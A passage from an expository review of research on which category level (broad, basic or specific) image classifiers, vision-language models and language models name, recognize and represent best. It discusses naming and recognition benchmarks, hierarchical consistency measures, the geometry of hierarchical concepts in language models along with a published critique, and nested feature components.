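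### Why the studies seem to favour different levels

These studies compare different pairs of levels, and none trained the same network on the same images at all three. Peterson and colleagues found basic labels better than specific ones for matching human judgments, but did not test superordinate labels. Ahn and colleagues compared superordinate with basic labels and left out specific ones. Mehta and Bonner compared very broad labels with mostly specific ones and skipped most of the range where basic categories lie. The results on human similarity judgments fit the idea that broader labels generally help, at least until there are too few classes, and do not show that the basic level is special.

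The brain results are harder to reconcile. Superordinate labels alone gave the weakest match in Ahn and colleagues' study, whereas eight broad classes were enough in Mehta and Bonner's. One possible reason is that Ahn and colleagues used scans of people looking at the same 30 categories their networks had learned, which would favour labels that separate those categories. Mehta and Bonner used scans of people looking at natural scenes that did not belong to a fixed set of training classes. The studies also differed in the size of their networks and the number of people scanned.

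The studies also measured different outcomes. Wang and Cottrell measured accuracy on 1,000 mostly specific classes, while Ahn and colleagues and Mehta and Bonner tested agreement with human similarity judgments. The similarity tests contained few fine distinctions. In Ahn and colleagues' test, only about 5 percent of the trials used three objects from one superordinate category. The objects in Mehta and Bonner's test included gorillas, engines and asparagus, and a network can get many of these comparisons right by separating animals, vehicles and food. A high score therefore does not mean that the network can tell a terrier from a spaniel. Mehta and Bonner measured each network's recognition accuracy only on the classes it had learned, and they acknowledge that fine recognition requires more than a few broad distinctions.

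Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show mathematically what specific labels add. Suppose a network assigns probability p to the correct specific class and a total probability P to all the classes in its broad category. The usual training penalty for the specific label is −ln p, which they split into two parts:

−ln p = −ln P − ln(p/P)

The first part is the penalty for the broad label, and the second is the penalty for confusing classes within the broad category. For a picture of a terrier, suppose the network gives "terrier" a probability of 0.5, "spaniel" 0.3 and "ferry" 0.2. The penalty for the specific label is 0.69, of which 0.22 comes from the probability given to "ferry" and 0.47 from the probability given to "spaniel". Training on "animal" and "vehicle" removes the second part, so it no longer directly rewards the network for separating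 the two breeds.

Training on specific labels can also change how well a network performs a broad task. Pirovano and colleagues trained small networks to sort images into two broad classes, using either broad or specific labels. Specific labels tended to improve performance when there were few images relative to the number of weights in the network, and to reduce it when there were many.

The effect also depended on how the specific classes were grouped. Specific labels consistently helped when the task was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, because it required distinguishing cats from dogs anyway. They never helped when the task was to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, since distinguishing cats from dogs then contributed little to the answer. AlexNet, which had far more weights per image than the small networks, did not show the same trend as the amount of data changed,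 so these results do not give a general rule for large models.

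## Which level vision-language models name and recognize best

An image classifier can only choose among the labels it was trained on. A vision-language model learns from images and text together and can match an image to words or describe it, so it can label the same picture "terrier", "dog" or "animal". Researchers can therefore test which level of name it tends to use, much as Rosch tested people. They can also choose the level themselves and measure how well the model recognizes things at that level.

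### What models call things when free to choose

*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested two models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Molmo 7B-D. The images came from ecoset, 50 from each of its 565 everyday categories, or 28,250 in all. The prompt was "Describe the main subject in this image in minimal words". Without the request for brevity, the models wrote long descriptions that mixed category levels. One answer first called its subject an "Air Canada passenger plane" and later a "plane".

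Sawyer and colleagues counted an answer as basic-level if it contained the ecoset name for the image. By this measure, Llama gave 17,030 basic-level answers (60 percent) and Molmo gave 14,766 (52 percent). The researchers conclude that both models prefer the basic level, as people do. But the people in Rosch's free-naming experiment used basic-level names 99 percent of the time.

The other 40 percent of Llama's answers are hard to interpret. The researchers treat them as superordinate or subordinate, without counting the two separately, but some may be neither. The answer "plane" would not match the ecoset name "airplane", for example, although both are at the same level. Misidentified objects and mislabelled images also end up in this group. A subordinate answer such as "Boston terrier dog", on the other hand, would count as basic because it contains "dog". The true rate of basic-level naming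 could therefore be higher or lower than 60 percent.

The researchers compare their results with a baseline of 50 percent, reasoning that the basic level is by definition the one people use most. A level that appears in more than half of the answers is the most common one, as long as few answers mix levels. But a model that picked at random from three correct names would use the basic one only a third of the time, and a level could be the most common of the three with 40 percent.

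Sawyer and colleagues also report that the models used basic-level names more for biological categories (such as antelopes) than for others (such as anchors), and less when told to answer as an expert. They tested each difference with a z statistic, which divides the difference between two rates by the amount of random variation to expect in it:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images, and p is the rate for both groups combined. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are conventionally significant. There were 204 biological categories, with 10,200 images, and 361 others, with 18,050. The published counts give much smaller values than the published statistics:

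| Comparison | Model | Basic-level rates | Published z | Recalculated z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological against other | Llama | 63.0% and 58.8% | 38 | 7.0 |
| Biological against other | Molmo | 54.0% and 51.3% | 30 | 4.4 |
| Plain against expert prompt | Llama | 60.3% and 54.4% | 77 | 14.0 |
| Plain against expert prompt | Molmo | 52.3% and 49.2% | 17 | 7.3 |
| Biological against other, expert prompt | Llama | 60.0% and 51.3% | 50 | 14.1 |
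| Biological against other, expert prompt | Molmo | 48.9% and 49.4% | 9 | −0.7 |

Most of the differences remain significant, but Molmo's biological difference under the expert prompt disappears. (The percentages printed in the paper fit a split of 202 and 363 categories better. That would raise Llama's first value to 8.5 and change Molmo's last to 0.5, which is still no difference.)

Even the recalculated values for the biological comparison are probably too large, because the formula treats every image as an independent trial. If a model calls most aircraft "planes", nearly all 50 images in the "airplane" category will fail to match, so their results are correlated. A correlation of r between the results for two images of the same category multiplies the variance by 1 + 49r. Llama's value of 7.0 would fall below the threshold if r were above about 0.24. Artefacts may also have more everyday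 synonyms than animals, which would lower their match rate even if models named both at the same level.

The expert prompt asked the model to name the kind of expert who studies the object, say that it was such an expert, and then describe the object. Human experts use more subordinate names in their own field, and the researchers interpret the models' lower rate of basic-level names as the same effect. But they did not count the subordinate names. They also cut off every answer after 30 tokens, some of which the model had to use to introduce itself. An answer that ended before it named the object would have lowered the rate of basic-level names.

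Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open model, to name the main object in photographs from datasets with narrow labels, such as pet breeds or car models. A separate language model then compared each answer with the label and sorted the answers by level. It classed "warbler" as slightly broader than "golden-winged warbler" and "dog" as much broader than "Samoyed".

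| Answer compared with the label | Flowers, food, pets | The same, told to be specific | Cars, aircraft | The same, told to be specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As narrow or narrower | 39.5% | 51.2% | 4.0% | 12.8% |
| Slightly broader | 4.3% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 29.3% |
| Much broader | 39.4% | 22.4% | 74.5% | 45.6% |
| No answer | 1.4% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 16.8% | 8.1% | 11.0% |

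The model gave much broader names for three quarters of the cars and aircraft but for only two fifths of the flowers, food and pets. Calling a Samoyed an "animal" would also count as much broader, so the figures show that the model prefers names above the subordinate level, but not that it prefers the basic level in particular.

The model may have given broad answers because it had not learned the narrow names. To check, Angheben and colleagues ran it 64 times on each image and kept the best answer. For flowers, food and pets, 74 percent of the best answers were as narrow as the label, and fewer than 2 percent were wrong. These figures overstate how much the model had learned, since 64 guesses among common flowers will sometimes include the right one by chance.

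Their training experiment is more convincing. They gave the model 3,000 photographs of birds and had it answer ten times for each. They rewarded any answer at least as specific as the best of the ten, so a broad answer still earned the reward when the model could do no better. Afterwards, 69 percent of its answers for flowers, food and pets were as narrow as the label, up from 39.5 percent, and the share of wrong answers did not rise. For cars and aircraft, the share of answers much broader than the label fell from 74.5 to 5.1 percent, though the share of wrong answers rose from 8.1 to 14.5 percent. The model can't have learned the names of cars from photographs of birds, so it must have learned many of them earlier, and the training made it use them more readily.

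### Recognition at a level the researcher chooses

CLIP and similar models score how well a picture matches a piece of text, such as "a photo of a leopard", rather than producing words. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used these scores in one of the first tests of whether such models recognize broad and narrow categories equally well. It added the 820 broader WordNet categories above the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so that a leopard was also a big cat, a feline, a mammal and so on.

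For each category, they ranked all the images by their scores and measured how close to the top the correct ones came. A perfect ranking gets 100, and a random one gets roughly the percentage of images that belong to the category, which is 0.1 for a single ImageNet class but about 40 for "animal". Because this baseline varies, results at different levels are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues instead compared two ways of recognizing the same broad category. For felines, the direct method matched the image with the word "feline", while the indirect method matched it with "lion", "tiger", "leopard" and the other narrow classes of felines and took the highest score.

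| Model and training data | Narrow classes | Broad categories, direct | Broad categories, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large) | 65.1 | 33.6 | 72.3 |
| OpenCLIP (largest) | 68.3 | 32.7 | 74.9 |
| UniCL, web captions | 35.8 | 20.1 | 47.6 |
| UniCL, ImageNet-21K labels | 26.3 | 38.2 | 41.2 |
| UniCL, both | 37.8 | 35.2 | 51.6 |

CLIP was much better at finding felines when the researchers never used the word "feline". The indirect method improved the results for 775 of the 820 broad categories. It has an unfair advantage, because it gets a complete list of the classes that the felines in the test belong to. But that can't be the whole explanation, because UniCL had the same advantage, and the gap between the two methods was only three points when it was trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection whose labels include many broad categories. The gap was 27 points when UniCL was trained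 on web captions.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these models are best at "moderately fine-grained" concepts. Direct scores generally rose with depth in WordNet and dropped at the deepest level, which contains rare breeds and types. But this does not show that the peak is at the basic level, because WordNet depth depends on how finely its editors divided each branch. "Vehicle" is at level 7 and "cougar" at level 15, and few people would use some of the names in between for anything in a photograph.

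Models that answer in words show what looks like the opposite pattern. Kim and Ji (2024), in *Finer*, asked several of them to identify the same images at three levels. On photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wild plants and animals, the models gave the correct name this often:

| Model | Broad ("bird") | Intermediate ("parrot") | Narrow ("owl parrot") |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 97% | 41% | 2% |
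| InstructBLIP (13B) | 98% | 50% | 4% |
| GPT-4V | 100% | 83% | 19% |

Kim and Ji call the first level superordinate, but "bird" and "car" are basic-level words for most people, as they were for Rosch's students. In Rosch's terms, the models were nearly perfect at the basic level and did worse at each level below it. The test had no level as broad as "animal", so its results do not contradict the finding that CLIP does poorly on very broad words.

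Here too, missing knowledge does not explain all the failures. GPT-4V named 19 percent of the species correctly, but 53 percent when it first had to list the visible features of the animal or plant. LLaVA-1.5 did better with a written list of a species' features than with a photograph of it. However, these written lists came from Wikipedia and mention the features that distinguish a species, which a model has to find for itself in a photograph.

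### The newest figures

Newer models still do worse as categories get narrower. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked InternVL3 multiple-choice questions about photographs of birds. It identified the class (bird or insect) correctly 99.8 percent of the time, the genus (albatross or gull) 90.8 percent and the species (black-footed or Laysan albatross) 61.2 percent. Accuracy also fell with narrower categories for every other model they tried, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash.

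As the names in these questions get narrower, the wrong options also get more similar to the right one, because the researchers drew them from the same parent category. Sofer and colleagues showed with photographs of scenes that this similarity alone can reverse which level people find easier. A question that offered "black-footed albatross" and "house fly" would use narrow names but be as easy as "bird or insect".

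*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) used open questions, which don't require choosing wrong answer options. It reported results for 18 open-weight models with up to 38 billion parameters. The models had to name the phylum, class, order, family, genus and species of organisms in 100,000 photographs.

Half of the photographs show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so a program that always answers "Chordata" without looking is right half the time. Rayeed and colleagues correct for this with

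(accuracy − blind accuracy) / (1 − blind accuracy)

which gives 0 for a model no better than the blind program and 1 for a perfect one. They report the corrected values for phylum and class, and the others follow from their figures in the same way.

| Rank | Average accuracy | Blind accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| Class | 0.545 | 0.100 | 0.49 |
| Order | 0.541 | 0.111 | 0.48 |
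| Family | 0.382 | 0.060 | 0.34 |
| Genus | 0.247 | 0.035 | 0.22 |
| Scientific name of species | 0.123 | 0.001 | 0.12 |

The uncorrected figures fall from the broadest rank to the narrowest, but the corrected ones are slightly higher for class, the rank of birds, mammals and insects, than for phylum. This small rise is the closest any of these tests comes to a peak in the middle, and it may only reflect how rarely phylum names such as "Chordata" appear next to photographs. Biological ranks are also a poor guide to the basic level, because "bird" and "dog" are both basic-level categories, but birds are a class and dogs are at or near the lowest rank.

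Increasing model size mostly improved accuracy at the broad ranks. From the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 to the 38-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 18.7 points for class and 6.5 for scientific name. The larger version of Qwen3-VL instead did worse on class and better on scientific name. The best of the 18 models named 27 percent of species correctly, compared with 54 percent for BioCLIP-2, a model specialized for organisms. BioCLIP-2 had an easier task because it chose from a fixed list and had been trained on the collection that the test images came from.

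### Whether answers at different levels agree

A model can be fairly accurate at every level and still give contradictory answers, such as "terrier" from one list and "cat" from another for the same picture. Hierarchical consistency is the agreement between a model's answers at different levels, so a consistent model that labels a picture "terrier" also labels it "dog". *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) measured this consistency with about a million four-choice questions. Each question covered one level, and the wrong options were the names at that level that another model rated most similar to the picture.

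Their main measure is hierarchical consistent accuracy:

HCA = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ [the answer for image i at level j is correct]

The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the product is 1 only if the model gets every level right. HCA is the share of the N images for which the product is 1. This is stricter than consistency. A model that calls a terrier a spaniel, a dog and an animal gives consistent answers but gets no credit for that image. Dividing HCA by accuracy at the narrowest level measures consistency more closely, because it gives the share of images named correctly at that level for which the broader answers were also right.

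| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: narrowest level | All levels | Ratio | GPT-4o: narrowest level | All levels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 75.0% | 66.4% | 88% | 87.3% | 82.0% | 94% |
| ImageNet animals | 80.5% | 64.1% | 80% | 85.5% | 67.7% | 79% |
| iNaturalist animals | 54.2% | 35.7% | 66% | 63.8% | 43.0% | 67% |
| iNaturalist plants | 55.0% | 32.8% | 60% | 63.0% | 35.5% | 56% |
| ImageNet artefacts | 85.6% | 21.1% | 25% | 86.1% | 27.6% | 32% |

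Some of the loss comes from the number of questions. The bird hierarchy has four levels and the iNaturalist ones have six. A model that is right 90 percent of the time at each level, independently, gets all four levels right for 66 percent of images and all six right for 53 percent.

Both models identified about 86 percent of the artefacts correctly at the narrowest level, but the ratio for artefacts is far lower than for any other set of images. The labels may be the reason. WordNet files many everyday objects under words such as "instrumentality", which few people would think of. Tan and colleagues also asked the questions without pictures, giving the correct narrow name instead. GPT-4o then got every level right for 99 percent of the birds but only 42 percent of the artefacts. Since it often missed the intended broader categories even when it was told what the object was, its failures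 on the artefact images are weak evidence about its vision.

Tan and colleagues use the text-only questions to support their main claim, that the language model inside an open vision-language model is what holds it back. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got every level right for 64 percent of the bird names. With pictures, it got the broader levels right for 67 percent of the birds whose species it had identified. The two figures were also close for ImageNet animals (68 and 70 percent) and iNaturalist animals (52 and 47 percent). In these cases the model seems limited by what it has learned about the names. For plants, it got 64 percent with names but only 42 percent with pictures, so something else must go wrong as well. GPT-4o was nearly perfect with the names of animals and plants, and Tan and colleagues do not extend their claim to it.

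They then tested whether the information was missing from Qwen2.5-VL-7B or present but unused. For each level, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations for the pictures. These classifiers were more accurate than the model's own answers at the narrowest level and much more consistent across levels. Results were similar whether the activations came from the image-processing part of the model, the step that passes them to the language model, or the last layer. Classifiers trained on the language model's activations for names alone were nearly perfect in the later layers.

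So the model keeps enough information to tell the categories apart. But the classifiers had an advantage, because their training labels showed them which species belong to which order, while the model had to recall this. Not all models preserve visual detail this well, either. Kim and Ji found that LLaVA-1.5 loses a substantial amount of it at the step that passes images to the language model. Yu and colleagues found that a classifier trained on LLaVA's activations identified 79.8 percent of bird species before this kind of alignment with text and 73.2 percent after it.

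Training on the questions helped only partly. After Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions about plants, its HCA for plants rose from 17.7 to 29.3 percent with pictures and from 64.2 to 84.9 percent with names. Its HCA for iNaturalist animals, which were not in this training, rose by 4.0 points with pictures and 13.6 with names. The researchers see the larger gains with names as further support for their claim, although the two gains were about equal for birds. Rewording the questions made little difference in their tests. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) reports that consistency improves when the prompt also includes the choices for the narrowest level.

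### Why the results differ

Some of the largest differences come from how the question is asked. When Rayeed and colleagues asked models an open question about each organism's common name, the models gave the exact name 3.9 percent of the time. They chose it 64.5 percent of the time from four options, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the models can recognize names they cannot recall. But the wrong options were random members of the same biological class, so a model could pick "yellow warbler" over, say, a duck, an owl and a heron just by seeing that the bird was small and yellow.

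Giving a model a list of names to choose from does not always improve its accuracy. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares free answers with choices from a list of ImageNet class names. Qwen3-VL was right 68.7 percent of the time with free answers and 63.9 percent with the list, and LLaVA-OneVision fell from 62.0 percent with free answers to 43.4 percent with the list. InternVL3.5 did better with the list (64.1 percent, against 59.2 percent with free answers). However, the researchers matched each free answer to the class with the most similar meaning, so a model did not need to produce the exact class name.

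How a test scores broad answers matters just as much. "Bird" is a correct description of a yellow warbler, but a test that requires the exact common name marks it wrong, just as it would mark "mushroom" wrong. A model that strongly prefers basic-level names would therefore look as if it couldn't recognize species. In *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) propose giving partial credit with two scores. Both scores compare the answer and all the categories above it with the true label and all the categories above that. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's categories that are true of the object, and hierarchical recall is the share of the object's categories that the answer covers.

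If the correct label is "terrier" and the hierarchy is animal, dog, terrier, the answer "dog" has a precision of 1, because "dog" and "animal" are true, and a recall of 2/3, because "terrier" is missing. "Spaniel" has the same recall but a precision of 2/3. An exact-match test scores both answers zero, even though "dog" is vague rather than mistaken.

Word frequency may explain why CLIP seems to favour narrow names while models that generate text seem to favour broad ones. Xu and colleagues counted class names in the web captions used to train OpenCLIP and found that very broad names and the narrowest names were both rare. The indirect method helped more when the narrow names appeared more often relative to the broad name above them (a correlation of 0.43). Angheben and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that their model gives broad answers because broad words were more common in its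 training. Yu and colleagues show examples of captions used to connect images with language models, in which the animals are described only as "a cat", "dog" and "a small brown bird".

These explanations are compatible if the most common words in captions are neither the broadest nor the narrowest. People write "dog" more often than "canine" or "Samoyed", so the same model would appear to favour narrow names when "canine" is compared with the words below it, and broad names when "Samoyed" is compared with the words above it. Basic-level words would have an advantage over both broader and narrower ones because people use them most, as in Rogers and McClelland's simulation of naming. The evidence for this is still indirect. A correlation of 0.43 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and none of these studies trained a model on captions that used broad, basic and narrow names equally often.

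## How category levels are arranged in a model's activations

Tan and colleagues' classifiers could identify a picture's category at each level from a model's activations, even though the model's own answers were often inconsistent across levels. The same activations can therefore encode "animal", "dog" and "terrier" at once. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple arrangement that would allow this in language models.

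### A parent plus a perpendicular step

The output layer of a language model has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model turns the text so far into another vector, the context vector, and scores each token by the dot product of the context vector and the token's vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If one token's score rises by 1 and another's stays the same, the odds of the first against the second grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Adding a vector to the context vector changes each token's score by the dot product of the added vector and the token's vector.

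Park and colleagues define the vector for "animal" as one that, when added, makes animal words more probable without changing the odds between, say, a mammal and a bird. A vector that changed those odds would be partly a vector for "mammal". They prove that the "animal" vector has the same dot product with every animal word and, with a suitable choice of origin, a dot product of zero with every other word. They expect this to hold only approximately in real models. The shared dot product also gives the vector a definite length, so it makes sense to add and subtract category vectors.

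The vector for a narrower category is therefore its parent's vector plus a step perpendicular to the parent. For example, in three dimensions, let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "dog" (2, 2, 0) and "terrier" (2, 2, 2). The step from animal to dog is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal" because their dot product is zero. The step from dog to terrier is (0, 0, 2), which is perpendicular to both "dog" and the first step. Suppose the output layer has the word vectors terrier (2, 2, 2), spaniel (2, 2, −4), robin (2, −2, 0) and canoe (0, 0, 0). Adding each category vector changes the words' scores as follows.

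| Added vector | "terrier" | "spaniel" | "robin" | "canoe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Dog | +8 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog minus animal | +4 | +4 | −4 | 0 |

The animal vector multiplies the odds of each animal against "canoe" by e⁴, or about 55, without changing the odds among the animals. A slanted vector such as (2, 1, 0) would add 6 to the logit of "terrier" and 2 to that of "robin", so it would partly represent "dog" as well as "animal".

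Sibling categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. The proof assumes that the model can give the siblings any combination of probabilities. If the three categories' vectors were on one line, no move along it could make fish more probable without changing the odds between mammals and birds. Unlike the class means in neural collapse, the corners do not have to be equally far apart.

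Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates, and the model's predictions do not settle which coordinates to use. Doubling the second coordinate of every word vector and halving that of every context vector would leave all the scores the same but change the angles between words. Park and colleagues want coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman, are perpendicular. They estimate them with

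g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − E[γ])

where γ(y) is the original vector of word y, E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is the table of covariances between coordinates. This is the whitening that the linear theory of learning applied to inputs. Centring the vectors without whitening them was not enough to make the steps perpendicular in Gemma 2B, the main model in the study.

### Tests on WordNet

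Park and colleagues took every WordNet category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, a total of 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They used 70 percent of each category's words to estimate a vector for it, looking for a direction along which the words have nearly equal values, well away from zero. They then measured the remaining words on a scale where, according to the theory, members of the category should score 1 and other words 0. For most noun categories, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also fell to about 0. The results were similar for verbs and for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B.

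They also calculated how adding a broad contrast affects a narrower one, measured as the average change in the difference between two words' scores.

| Added contrast | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 | Crystal to food | 0.4 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 | Athlete to player | −0.2 |

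The averages in the last column hide some variation. For mammals and reptiles the standard deviation is 1.2, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often change by a factor of about three in either direction. The researchers also estimated the vectors for this table from all the words, including the ones they tested, using a method designed to give a category's words equal values. The small changes are therefore partly a product of the method, and the held-out words are better evidence.

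Finally, they measured the cosine of the angle between each parent's vector and the vector from that parent to its child. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, which means the two vectors were nearly perpendicular.

The method covers only the output layer and categories whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines intermediate layers and longer names, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) recovers hierarchies without relying on right angles. It estimates a direction for each attribute and treats one concept as a kind of another if the first scores highly on the second's attributes. Its best F1 score was 77.1 out of 100, for WordNet's animals, which was better than comparing category averages or guessing. (F1 combines the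 share of proposed relations that are correct with the share of true relations found.)

### What random vectors would show

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, argues that almost any set of categories would produce this geometry. The critics ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated things, and got similar plots. They also got similar plots with an output layer of random numbers. Words for joy also appeared perpendicular to sadness, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

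Part of the explanation is whitening, which pushes the word vectors towards right angles with one another. In a model with six tokens and six dimensions, it can make all six vectors exactly perpendicular. Call the tokens a to f, give each vector a length of 1, and put a, b and c in a category. The average of their vectors is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself, so the step from the category to a is perpendicular to the category whatever the tokens mean. (The critics use the sum of the three vectors, for which this relation fails. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires.)

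Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its word vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with cosines that typically differ from 0 by about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Random points form simplices even more easily. For example, three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, which almost never happens with random points in 2,048 dimensions.

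Kiho Park agreed in a reply that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the team added three.

One control replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosines between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child were then far from 0, so high dimensions alone do not produce the result. If the two categories' vectors are perpendicular and equally long, this cosine is −0.71. It is 0 only if the child's component along the parent's vector equals that vector, which is not the case for unrelated vectors.

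Another baseline shuffled the word vectors but kept each category's list of members, so a child category might consist of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent of those words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The steps were still perpendicular. Park and colleagues attribute this to the shared words, as in the six-token example. The critics were therefore right that perpendicular steps are not evidence of meaning when the parent's list includes all of the child's words.

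The last baseline drew a separate 70 percent of the words for each category, so some of the child's words were missing from the parent's estimate. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, while the shuffled ones fell to around −0.2, about nine times the typical chance deviation. This control is less informative for small categories. If the vectors are averages of perpendicular word vectors, shuffling should give about −0.2 for a child with 40 percent of its parent's words, but only −0.07 for a child with 5 percent.

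The remaining result is close to what tests on held-out words had already shown. The step from a parent category to its child is perpendicular to the parent's vector when the child's words average 1 on the parent's scale. In Gemma, this holds even for words that weren't used to estimate the parent, a test that a nonsense category could pass only by luck.

Kiho Park also pointed out that the critics had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference between the two was 0.68. The perpendicular relation therefore does not appear between these two categories, neither of which contains the other. The positive 0.22 is expected for categories that share the parent "emotion", but it also means that these coordinates do not represent opposites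 as opposite directions.

The surviving result, the approximate right angles, does not require a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart found a similar structure in word2vec and argue that these angles follow from word co-occurrence and do not depend on categories being exactly perpendicular.

### The same geometry after training on images

Training on pictures could change this arrangement, since terriers and spaniels look alike whatever people write about them. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with the vision-language models built on them. In the main test, which used only text, the models read a description of a scene that mentioned, say, a dog, and then answered whether the scene contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it also answered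 correctly when asked about each of four wrong categories. The vision-trained model did better in every pair but one.

This was not because it had learned more about which categories contain which. When the researchers asked whether a cat is an animal, and similar questions about 275 other pairs of categories, most vision-trained models did about as well as their text-only partners. They then used Park and colleagues' method to measure how similar the categories were in each model's output layer. These similarities had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 between each vision-trained model and its partner. Much of this agreement is inherited, because each vision-trained model starts from its partner's weights. For all 14 models, the correlation with distances in WordNet was only 0.38 to 0.43, so WordNet describes the arrangement loosely.

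Qin and colleagues looked more closely at one pair of models, based on Qwen2.5, and found that the two differed in how they handled a question. In the vision-trained model, the similarity between the activations for "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question predicted a correct answer better than in the other model. Its activations also separated questions with a true broader category more clearly from questions with a false one. They conclude that training on images helps a model use its knowledge of categories rather than changing that knowledge, although these comparisons cannot establish the cause.

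The vision-trained model also did better on broader categories whose members look alike, such as "equine", than on visually mixed ones such as "animal". The estimated effect of visual similarity was 0.52 (standard error 0.19) for this model and 0.23 (standard error 0.17) for the text-only model, so the two estimates are not clearly different. Rosch and colleagues found that members of categories above the basic level mostly don't share a shape, so training on images might help least with superordinate words. Qin and colleagues did not test this by sorting their categories by level.

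### Components that grow as the question narrows

If a narrower category is a broader one plus something extra, the parts of a network that handle it might be nested in the same way. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders to find the most active features in each layer, then linked features in adjacent layers whose activations rose and fell together over a prompt. They removed any feature that was active in more than 1 percent of ordinary text, which left small connected groups they call components. They tested what components do by switching them off or amplifying them. For instance, they could make the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria by switching off the component for China and amplifying the one for Nigeria.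 Such swaps between countries worked 96 percent of the time.

Researchers asked a model for the biological class, order and family of 26 animals. For a given species, the component of the model's activations that affected its answer about class was generally contained in the component for order, which was contained in the component for family. So when the question was about a narrower category, the model used the same features plus additional ones.

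This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on countries. Deng and colleagues put it in an appendix because the model made mistakes on the questions and changing the components did not steer its answers well. They do not report how often the containment held. Large overlaps are also unsurprising because all three questions were about the same animal, and the component for China was identical whether the question was about its capital or its currency. The growth from class to family is more interesting, but it could come from the family question being harder, since the names of families are rarer than those of classes.

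Other studies find overlap rather than full containment. *ExpertLens* (2025) identifies individual units that respond to a concept, and reports a 42 percent overlap between the units for "animal" and those for particular animals. The overlap with "animal" was 8 percent for a random group of related concepts, such as items of clothing, and under 1 percent for random concepts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looks for circuits, the sets of connections that produce a particular output, in image transformers. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more connections with each other than either did with the circuit for a revolver. But repeated searches for the circuit of a single class also found only partly the same connections. To support a claim that one circuit contains another, the differences between levels must therefore be larger than those between searches.

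### Measuring a privileged level

Park and colleagues' geometry is the same for "dog" as for broader and narrower categories. At every level of the hierarchy, each category has a vector and each step is perpendicular to the one before. Vector length doesn't distinguish a basic level either, because the narrowest category always has the longest vector. The squared length of a child is that of its parent plus that of the step, which in the example gives 4 for "animal", 8 for "dog" and 12 for "terrier".

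The co-occurrence account doesn't single out a level either. In Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, each additional step between two words in WordNet reduces their adjusted co-occurrence to about 29 percent of its previous value. But they averaged over all pairs at a given distance, which would hide any unusually sharp division at the basic level.

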